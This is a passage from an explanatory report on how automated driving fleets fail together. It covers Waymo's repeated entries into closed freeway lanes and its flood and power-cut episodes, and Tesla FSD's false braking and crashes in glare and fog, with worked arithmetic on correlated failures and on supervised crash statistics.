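Cars that run the same software can also fail together when something unusual happens on the road, even without a software update. In 2026, groups of Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction, and Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet after one car entered a flood. A few months earlier, a power cut in San Francisco had left many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. No one was injured in the closed lanes or the flood, so these cases matter mainly because many cars could make the same mistake on the same day.

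### Closed lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company began offering public rides on them in November 2025. The cars first had trouble with closures in Phoenix the following spring. They drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that none of the 13 entries led to a collision or injury.

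The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel. Waymo said the Bay Area entries happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

The second cause is a planning error. Waymo has not named the other hazards, but suppose a slow lorry is merging ahead and there is an empty lane beyond a row of cones. Software that penalises getting close to the lorry much more than crossing the cones will choose the empty lane. This can be reasonable, since a good driver would also go through cones to avoid a crash. It is a mistake if the lorry poses little danger, or if the car then carries on at speed among road workers.

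Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, and independent lapses would hardly ever cluster like that. A closure stays in place for hours, and each Waymo car meets the same signs and cones with the same software, much as two of them hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix. A company that owns its fleet has a safeguard that private drivers lack, because the first car to enter a closed lane could alert the company, which could then mark the lane as closed for the others. Waymo did not say whether the seven cars entered the same closure or how far apart they were, so it is unclear whether such a warning could have helped on 18 May.

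Waymo noticed these events faster than the school bus violations. Its Field Safety Committee met the day after the five Phoenix entries and again the day after the Bay Area ones, and restricted freeway driving both times. The single entry on 11 April had gone unreviewed for nine days. One entry can look like an oddity, and the pattern probably became obvious only after five more in a day.

Some of the cars were carrying passengers. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple in San Francisco whose robotaxi drove them through a construction zone at dangerous speed in May while police chased it. A passenger in a human-driven taxi could have told the driver to stop.

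### The closures in the autumn, and California's ban

Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and made remote assistance staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

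The entries resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes the later dates from Waymo's November filing.

| Waymo's response in 2026 | Next entries that Waymo listed |
|---|---|
| April: limits on freeway driving, then better awareness of closures | Seven cars on 18 May |
| May and June: limits on freeway driving, then new software | Eight events from 1 October to 6 November |
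| 6 November: a further update | Three cars on 9 November |
| November: no driverless freeway rides | None, while the limit lasts |

The update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three cars drove into a coned-off closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

So none of the fixes ended the problem, though the June software may have reduced it. Waymo listed no entries from July to September, while its fleet was growing. The June filing is not enough to tell whether the rate fell, because it does not give the number of closures the cars passed correctly in each period.

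From 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from driving or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV's spokesperson told KQED that repeated incursions into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that they had continued after the spring's restrictions and corrections (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)). The restriction will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed another recall, which Rivers says covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet.

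Waymo has pointed out that the cars on US 101 hit nobody, and the same is true of all 24 entries it listed between April and November. But 24 entries are too few to show that the risk is low. If one in ten led to a collision, 24 in a row without one would still happen about 8% of the time. Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because cars that enter a closure on the same night may all pass while the workers are at the other end. Construction workers on foot are also especially at risk because they expect a closed lane to be empty. The DMV had good reason to act before there was a collision.

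People drive into closed lanes as well. They miss a sign in the dark, follow the car in front through a gap in the cones, or are drunk. Waymo's filing gives no rate for human drivers, so it does not show whether the cars do this more often. An attentive person can miss a ramp closure sign, but would realise where they were and slow down on finding cones, lights and machinery all around. Waymo's cars had trouble doing this, since the company's June remedy had to improve how they recognised the zone and make them slow down once they suspected they were in one.

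### When a police officer takes over the road

The day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break, in which one or more police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked that too, as Rivers describes. Another driver's video spread on social media, and the DMV cited the incident in its order.

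Waymo has not explained how its software interpreted the police car. The software may have treated the car as a slow vehicle to overtake and the shoulder as free space. In June, Waymo had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles. That change applies only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on an otherwise normal stretch of road.

There is no data on how often people try to pass a traffic break, only an anecdote. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, recalls meeting one soon after moving to California. He had no idea what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He is only one driver, but his story is convincing because people don't need to know about traffic breaks to see that an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing wants other drivers to stay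 back. A person who did try to get past would more likely be impatient than confused.

The second recall of 19 November concerned junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

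The summary of Rivers's article describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car probably dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the person who had given it. If so, this is one of the clearest failures without a human counterpart since Uber's software discarded its record of where Elaine Herzberg had been. A driver whom an officer has told to wait still knows to wait when a bus blocks the view, because the signal stays in force until the officer changes it.

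The obvious fix is to make the car remember the signal, as some commercial cars remember a speed limit sign. But then the software has to determine when the signal no longer applies, because an officer may walk off without waving anyone through. Hogan lists other complications, such as someone other than an officer directing traffic, or an officer sending a robotaxi down a road that leads to a freeway it isn't allowed to use. He expects Waymo to solve these one by one, as human drivers do. This is plausible, but the cars have had the hand-signal update for only about a month, which is too short to tell whether it has worked.

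### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane (Quartz (2026)). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the road had a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

The car's sensors and software had therefore given it the information it needed. Waymo said the defect was that, on faster roads, its cars tended to slow but not stop for a lane that might be impassable. It did not say why the road's speed mattered. A reasonable guess is that the software accounts for the risk of a stopped car being hit from behind, and that this risk grows with speed.

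A car that meets water on the road should stop short of it, or turn off before reaching it, unless it can establish that the water is shallow. Slowing down is a good compromise between stopping and carrying on only if the harm falls steadily as the car slows, which is true of most road hazards but not of deep water. Suppose the software estimates a 70% chance that the water is a shallow puddle and a 30% chance that it is deep. Driving through at 20 mph is right for a puddle, but in deep water it is nearly as bad as driving through at 40, since the car can lose its grip or float at either speed.

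Human drivers also often see water across the road, slow down and drive in, because they can't judge the depth or don't want to turn back. The US National Weather Service has long warned that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into the water. That figure can't be compared with Waymo's record, because it is a share of deaths and doesn't measure how often drivers who meet a flood go in. It does show that the mistake is common and deadly among people. Judged by its cause, the San Antonio car's decision has a close human counterpart and doesn't belong among the failures peculiar to automated driving.

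Automated cars differ from human drivers in how many share the same error. Waymo estimated that all 3,791 vehicles it listed had the defect. In a storm, some human drivers will go into a flooded underpass, but others will turn round, partly because they can see the first car stuck in it.

On the day of the flood, Waymo imposed new limits, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars out of areas when faster roads there had a high risk of flooding. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall. The final remedy was still under development when Waymo filed its report in May, and NHTSA (2026) asked for an amended report once Waymo could describe the remedy.

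### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. People filmed Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

A few days after the outage, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California requires of everyone. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that they could go. The outage triggered many requests within a short time, the staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation as a precaution in its early days and now had to adapt it to a larger fleet.

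Each car behaved carefully on its own, but they all needed help from the same few people. Suppose a company has 1,000 robotaxis and 25 remote agents, who take one minute to handle each request. On a normal day, each car sends about one request an hour, which keeps about 17 of the 25 agents busy. In a blackout, each car reaches a dark traffic signal and requests help after every five minutes of driving.

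The agents can now answer 25 questions a minute between them, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 35. At any moment, about 875 cars are stopped at junctions that they could cross correctly. To keep up, the company would need about 167 agents, nearly seven times its usual number, on a Saturday with no notice.

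Waymo responded by trying to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote agents. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, this would help far more than hiring a few extra agents. But it also removes a check, and some of the questions will have been useful, such as whether a dark signal is off or hidden behind a tree. The following month, a remote agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, which suggests that the check was less useful than it seemed, at least when the car's own assessment was already right. Waymo can't find out on a test track whether the change works at the scale of a city, so it will probably find out during the next large outage.

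Remote assistance can work well when one car is in trouble. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. An agent with many other cars waiting could not have given it the same attention. Remote assistance also needs a mobile phone connection, which a long power cut can interrupt. An overloaded network had already stranded a group of robotaxis during a concert.

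Human drivers also cause jams at dark signals. Some hesitate, some go out of turn and a few drive through without stopping. But they don't need anyone's permission to cross, so one driver's hesitation doesn't make the driver at the next junction wait longer for remote help.

### How correlation changes the worst day

Philip Koopman argues that human drivers' errors are largely independent of one another, except when they share a cause such as fog or bad signs, while errors across an automated fleet may not be. This matters even when the average error rate is the same, as the arithmetic shows.

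Suppose that each of 1,000 cars has a 2% chance of getting stuck on a given day. The expected number of stuck cars is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, however the failures are related. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day departs from that average, depends on how they are related:

standard deviation = √( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ] )

Here n is the number of cars and p is each car's chance of getting stuck. The correlation ρ is 0 if the cars fail independently and 1 if either all of them fail or none do.

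| Correlation ρ | If one car is stuck, chance that another is | Expected number stuck | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 20 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 20 | 44 |
| 1 | 100% | 20 | 140 |

If the cars fail independently, nearly every day has between 10 and 35 stuck cars, and a company with 40 staff, each handling one car at a time, would almost never run short. If the cars all fail together, 98% of days have no stuck cars and the other 2% have 1,000. On those days each staff member would have 25 cars to free, and at ten minutes a car, freeing them all would take more than four hours.

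Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes, but even a small correlation can cause trouble. At ρ = 0.01, one stuck car raises the chance that another is stuck only from 2% to 3%, which would be hard to notice in a company's records, yet the standard deviation more than triples. A larger fleet doesn't solve this. If failures are independent, having ten times as many cars cuts the standard deviation from 22% of the average to 7%, which makes planning easier, but with a correlation of 0.01 it falls only from 73% to 70%.

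A fire engine needs at least one clear route. Suppose it has three possible routes to a house, and a stuck robotaxi blocks each of them 2% of the time. If the blockages are independent, all three routes are blocked about once in 125,000 calls. If they always happen together, all three are blocked once in 50 calls. The blockages are also likely to come when the fire service is busiest, because a storm or power cut that stops the cars causes other emergencies too. Police officers who might wave stuck cars through a dark junction depend on the cars' software to interpret hand signals, and Waymo had to repair that software in the same year.

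Failures that happen at the same time do more harm than scattered ones when they compete for something scarce, such as road space, tow trucks, remote agents or ambulances. If each failure does its own separate harm, such as a scraped bumper, then 1,000 scrapes on one day do about as much harm as 20 a day for 50 days, and the owner may even prefer to have them all on one day. The crash rate per million miles is the same whether the failures are clustered or spread out, so a regulator who looks only at that rate will not see the difference.

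### Restricting where and when the cars drive

In all three episodes, Waymo's quickest remedy was to limit its own service. Unlike a software fix, this can start within hours, before anyone knows the root cause, and doesn't rely on new code. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after its software fixes, whereas a complete freeway ban prevents such entries for as long as it lasts.

A partial limit is less certain to work. Waymo's flood rules depend on weather information and on knowing which roads are likely to flood, so a car could still encounter a flood after sudden rain on a road with no history of flooding. Lists of closures can also miss things. The Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance, and Waymo could have had them on its maps, but highway crews also close lanes at short notice after a crash. The car therefore still has to recognise floods and closures itself.

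Limits also have drawbacks. Freeways are generally safer per mile than city streets, so a robotaxi that avoids them is not necessarily taking a safer route, and some passengers will take the freeway with a human driver instead. People also need transport in bad weather. These are reasons to lift limits eventually, but Waymo seems to have lifted its freeway limits too readily in the spring. It began returning cars to freeways nine days after it started installing the June software, and the DMV has now taken over the decision in California. In the meantime, Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto. That is a sensible way to gather evidence about closures, since the specialist can take the wheel, and Waymo could have done it before returning to driverless rides in June.

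A power cut is harder to handle in this way. Waymo can decide before a trip to avoid freeways or a storm, but its cars are already on the road when the power fails. If it withdraws a whole fleet from a city at a few minutes' notice, hundreds of cars have to drive somewhere through junctions without working traffic lights, or stop where they are and block the road. A city that allows a large fleet should therefore ask the company where its cars would go if they all had to leave at once, and have it rehearse that plan with the fire service.

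## Tesla's driving software in customers' cars: glare, fog and false braking

Waymo could restrict its cars' freeway driving within a day because it owns them. Tesla supplies its driving software to car owners, who decide where and when to switch it on. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, but the owner has to supervise it. Tesla had 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions in the second quarter of 2026, 56% more than a year earlier.

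Tesla's software has braked for obstacles that did not exist, and it has kept driving through glare or fog when the car's cameras could no longer detect what was ahead. These two nearly opposite faults are among its best documented.

### How Tesla develops the software in owners' cars

Owners' cars record clips of driving, and Tesla uses some of them to train a neural network. According to *Article 39*, Tesla's safety case for European approval, the network learns to imitate safe human driving. Tesla sends a new version over the air to a small group of owners and later to more. The owners supervise it on ordinary roads. When it makes a mistake, they take over or complain, and Tesla can correct the fault in a later version.

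This process works only for behaviour that someone regards as a mistake. In October 2020, Tesla sent an early-access group a release with a "rolling stop" feature, which let cars pass stop signs without stopping completely. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) records that the company decided to disable it 15 months later, in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. The feature worked as Tesla intended, and many drivers do the same thing, so owners had little reason to report it.

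Tesla defends the method mainly with its crash figures. It writes that "the magnitude of improved real-world safety using FSD (Supervised) is clear and undeniable". Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD on, according to Electrek, a news site about electric cars. According to Tesla's figures in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, Teslas that people drive themselves, with safety features such as automatic emergency braking, have one every 2.2 million miles, and US drivers in general have one every 660,000. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, dismisses the figures as "marketing puffery", partly because the average US car is more than 12 years old.

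By November 2026, owners had driven more than 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles) with Tesla's driver assistance, according to a company statement in Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026).

### Owners must still supervise

As of December 2026, owners may not use FSD unsupervised. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) explains that the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times. On 21 October, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told shareholders to expect unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. But Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) points out that owners would be adding their cars to a robotaxi fleet that Tesla manages. The cars could drive themselves only in that fleet's service areas, which mostly cover small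 parts of six US metropolitan areas.

Tesla began operating a small number of its own driverless Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, as a commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla may deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, but Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would have no way to use them.

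Tesla's robotaxis had covered 10 million miles by 2 December. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this total includes supervised driving. Owners have driven about 1,700 miles with driver assistance for every robotaxi mile, so even if all the robotaxi miles were unsupervised, nearly all the road evidence about Tesla's software comes from cars in which a person could step in.

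### The release that Tesla withdrew within a day

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new release to owners in its early-access group. By the next morning, some were reporting collision warnings and emergency braking with nothing in the way. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company cancelled the release within hours for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others it switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an older version, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and found the cause. They tested a corrected release overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday the company decided on a recall.

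The fault was in the communication between two of the car's computer chips. One chip sleeps while a parked car is on standby, and with the new release its connection to the other could fail when the car woke up. The neural networks that process video on the chip that had been asleep then ran less consistently, so the software sometimes calculated a negative speed for another vehicle. Tesla does not explain what a negative speed means, but it presumably indicates a vehicle coming towards the car, which would justify braking if it were correct.

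A test that began with the car fully powered on would have missed this fault. Owners found it overnight because they parked their cars and drove them again the next morning. Human drivers also brake for things that turn out to be harmless, but how they last parked doesn't affect their judgment of other cars' speeds.

The staged release limited the damage. The recall covered 11,728 cars, and Tesla received 39 reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes. If Tesla had sent the release to all 2.4 million cars that NHTSA later counted as having FSD, it would have received about 8,000 reports at the same rate. Tesla fixed the fault in two days, while Waymo needed several weeks to find and fix its school bus fault.

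This speed depended partly on how obvious the fault was. Each false alarm came with a chime and a message, so owners noticed immediately and had something definite to report. Tesla's stopgap left cars with emergency braking switched off, so they had less protection in a real emergency until the new release arrived.

### Thousands of complaints about braking for nothing

A less dramatic kind of false braking went on for much longer. From November 2021, more and more Tesla owners told NHTSA that their cars had slowed suddenly on a clear road while driver assistance was on. The agency had 99 such complaints by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists about 25,900 distinct incidents, most of them from Tesla's records.

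In a typical complaint, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. That could be anything from gentle slowing to braking almost as hard as a car can. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

A car following two seconds behind a Tesla at 70 mph has a gap of about 63 metres. If the Tesla loses 20 mph over two seconds, the gap shrinks by only 9 metres in that time. A driver following half a second behind has a gap of 16 metres and would have to react almost at once.

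Some of the incidents in Tesla's data were consistent with its move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released two updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the false braking. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably caused much of the decline, but the number of complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, so it is an imperfect measure of how often cars braked falsely.

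NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. It cited a low demonstrated hazard and said that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, in which a Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane. Other vehicles hit the stopped cars, and both Tesla drivers died. Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In those reports, Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on and the cars were stationary, but it blacked out the description of events and the software version as confidential.

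These stops should not be counted as false braking without knowing why the cars stopped. For example, Tesla designed FSD to slow to a halt when a driver ignores repeated warnings, and a driver may have fallen ill or asleep. If so, the software did what Tesla intended and left an unresponsive person in a freeway lane. Both cars were 2020 models, so the investigation that NHTSA had closed did not cover them.

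A car that brakes for fewer shadows may also miss more real obstacles, a trade-off that Uber's engineers had faced. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla what it had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes had led to more missed detections.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA sent that letter as part of a separate investigation. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) opened that investigation, citing four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on had entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

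By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine FSD crashes in reduced visibility (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). FSD has what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which should recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system failed to detect the poor view, gave no warning until just before the crash, or both. NHTSA adds that in each of the further crashes it found through Tesla's answers, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

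| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins to rely on cameras alone and introduces the degradation detection system |
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports that crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins to develop an update to the detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis |
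| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA requests more documents, with a deadline of 12 August |

According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even in those three, an earlier warning might have changed the crash without preventing it. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it still did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

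A late warning is of little use. A driver at 60 mph who takes two and a half seconds to respond and then brakes hard needs about 120 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in nearly four and a half seconds at that speed. In 2024 Tesla also made the warning less noticeable by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. There could be a sensible reason for this, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but a driver squinting into the sun may easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers.

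NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In its letter, the agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla does state on its website that FSD requires active supervision, but in smaller print at the bottom of the page.

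In the letter, NHTSA also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Radar works through fog and is not affected by sunlight, so the title seems to imply that radar would help in conditions that impair cameras. But Tesla has not published the document, and its argument could be different.

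The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA was examining six more possible incidents, and it usually completes this stage within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. It then either closes the case or seeks a recall.

### Why software may not register that it can't see

A dazzled driver usually knows it and slows down. Driving software can give the same output, no vehicle detected, whether the road is empty or a car is hidden.

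How much that result means depends on the view. Suppose there is a vehicle ahead 20% of the time. In clear conditions the software detects it in 99.9% of cases, and in heavy glare in only 50%. The chance that a vehicle is there although the software has detected none is:

clear view: (0.2 × 0.001) / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8) ≈ 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000

heavy glare: (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%, or 1 in 9

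A car can reasonably continue at full speed when the risk is 1 in 4,000, but not when there is glare and the risk is 1 in 9. If the software does not register the glare, it will treat the higher risk as the lower one. This is why a separate check on the cameras' view matters so much, and better detection of vehicles can't entirely replace it.

In April 2025, Tesla said it had eliminated the loss of performance in glare by developing "direct photon-counting". The term probably means that the software uses the camera's raw light readings instead of the usual processed picture, which loses some detail in very bright and dark areas. That could help a great deal with glare, but it could not reveal a car where the sun has driven the pixels to their maximum value. It would help less with fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests.

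Human drivers also crash in fog and low sun, often because they don't slow down enough even though they know the view is poor. They can also miss a gradual loss of visibility, such as when a windscreen gets dirty over several weeks. But an attentive driver would notice sudden glare or a bank of fog, and would not assume the road was empty just because they couldn't see any cars. The failure NHTSA describes therefore has little human counterpart, though the resulting crashes look familiar.

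Supervision is also a weaker safeguard here than in most situations, because low sun often dazzles the driver and the camera together. Suppose a driver normally catches 98 out of 100 dangerous errors, but only 60 when facing the sun. Twenty times as many errors would then lead to a crash, even if the glare caused no extra errors. Condensation inside the camera housing, which Electrek mentions, impairs only the camera, so the driver sees the road clearly and has no hint that anything is wrong.

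### Whether the fleet learns

In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla wrote that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years and that its fleet covers that distance every three and a half minutes. It concluded, "This means FSD can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter".

At that rate the cars would cover about 75 billion miles a year. Tesla's European safety case counts nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, so people probably drove well over nine-tenths of the distance. Those miles can provide examples of good driving to imitate, but no FSD mistakes to correct.

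Even a mistake by FSD improves the software only if several things happen. The car has to record it, Tesla has to find the recording among millions of others and identify what went wrong, and the next release has to correct the error without causing a regression like Waymo's with school buses. (NHTSA noticed that Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure when discussing the detection system, and has asked for a definition.)

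Evidence points to a weakness in the second step. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes involving FSD uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it examined, so there may have been more than nine crashes. If Tesla has trouble finding all its crashes, it will probably have even more trouble finding near misses in which the car did not brake and the driver did not complain.

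Glare is also a problem for a network that learns by imitating drivers. If drivers always slowed down when the camera's view was washed out, the network could learn to do the same without any explicit check on its cameras. But a driver with sunglasses and a visor may see well and keep going at 70 mph. That recording could teach the network to maintain its speed even when the camera's picture is nearly useless. Tesla has not published enough about how it selects clips to show whether it avoids this problem.

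The record so far supports a more modest version of the claim. The fleet seems to be good at exposing faults that annoy drivers, but much less good at exposing those they don't notice. In October 2021 owners discovered a fault overnight and Tesla repaired it within two days, and complaints about false braking have almost disappeared. In both cases the fault was obvious to the driver, and ordinary engineering followed. Tesla began its update for glare and fog seven months after someone had died, and the update might have made a difference in a third of the known crashes.

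In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how many of its training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust, and how often the detection system misses a poor view or gives a false alarm. These figures would be more useful evidence than total mileage. Fewer missed poor views with each release, without many more false alarms, would be good evidence of learning.

### How a supervising driver hides failures

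*The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a problem with using data from human-driven vehicles to argue that an automated one will be safe. People avoid situations they know are dangerous, so the data have gaps where an automated system might fail. The paper's hypothetical example is an emergency braking system that works badly on tight bends. If drivers habitually slow down for such bends, the weakness may never show up in crash records. It would appear once a fully automated car relied on the same braking system and took the bends faster.

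The problem applies to FSD in two ways. Cautious owners may switch it off when they meet fog, so it accumulates few miles there. When it does make a dangerous error, an attentive owner takes over and there is no crash to count. The collision rate therefore depends on the owner as well as the software, and very different systems can have the same rate:

| Miles per dangerous error by the software | Share of errors the driver catches | Miles per collision with supervision | Miles per collision without it |
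|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 5 million | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 5 million | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 5 million | 1,000,000 |

These numbers are invented, apart from the 5 million, which is close to Tesla's reported figure. They show that the supervised rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the software is ready to drive without a supervisor. If the software made a tenth as many errors, but owners came to trust it and missed ten times as large a share of them, the collision rate would stay the same. When an owner asked whether he could text while using a recent version of FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

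Tesla replies in its European safety case that the driver is part of the design. It credits its low collision rates to the combination of software, driver monitoring, warnings and driver education, and calls judging FSD by its manoeuvres alone "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design". This is a fair answer while owners supervise, because the safety of sharing the road with today's Teslas depends on the whole combination. But it also means that these collision rates cannot show how safe the cars would be without a supervisor.

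Tesla says the most direct comparison available is with its own manually driven cars, because it uses the same vehicles and the same data. In that comparison, cars with FSD go 2.4 times as far between major collisions. However, Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, lighting or time of day, and that these may affect when drivers choose to use FSD. If owners tend to take over in low sun or fog, the comparison will favour FSD in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating.

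Tesla also offers evidence that drivers pay attention. Its monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes made with FSD in North America. This suggests that most drivers were watching the road, although 2.5% is still nearly 13 million lane changes. The figure is less reassuring about glare, because the system can check that a driver is facing the road but not whether they know that the software can no longer detect the car ahead.

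Tesla cites 793,000 miles driven by its engineering fleet in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD. This is too little driving to establish much. At the rate Tesla gives for ordinary US drivers, the expected number of major collisions over that distance is only 1.2, and the chance of having none is about 30%. The cars also carried Tesla's own test drivers, who would presumably catch more errors than a typical owner. Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities are more relevant to visibility, because Tesla breaks down the results by weather and time of day. It reports more than 230,000 tests with no safety-critical events, though a fixed route may include few of the sudden changes in visibility that preceded the crashes.

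A better way to find the errors that human supervision keeps out of the crash record would be to count the driver's interventions. After each takeover, Tesla could use the recording to simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not acted, and publish how often it would have crashed, with separate figures for glare, fog and darkness. The simulations would depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and many takeovers are only a matter of taste or convenience. The simulations would also miss owners who switched FSD off before the fog began, but they would still reveal many of these errors.

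## What the crash record shows and what it cannot show

A driverless car has no supervisor at the wheel to catch its errors, so its crash record reflects the software far more directly than Tesla's supervised record does. Waymo publishes how far its driverless cars travel, so researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. The cars do much better in these comparisons, which leave out most of the failures described in the preceding sections.

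### An independent comparison

The best evidence from outside the company comes from IIHS. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with the crash reports that companies had to send NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property or with a person driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as running over a bit of debris. That left 736 incidents.

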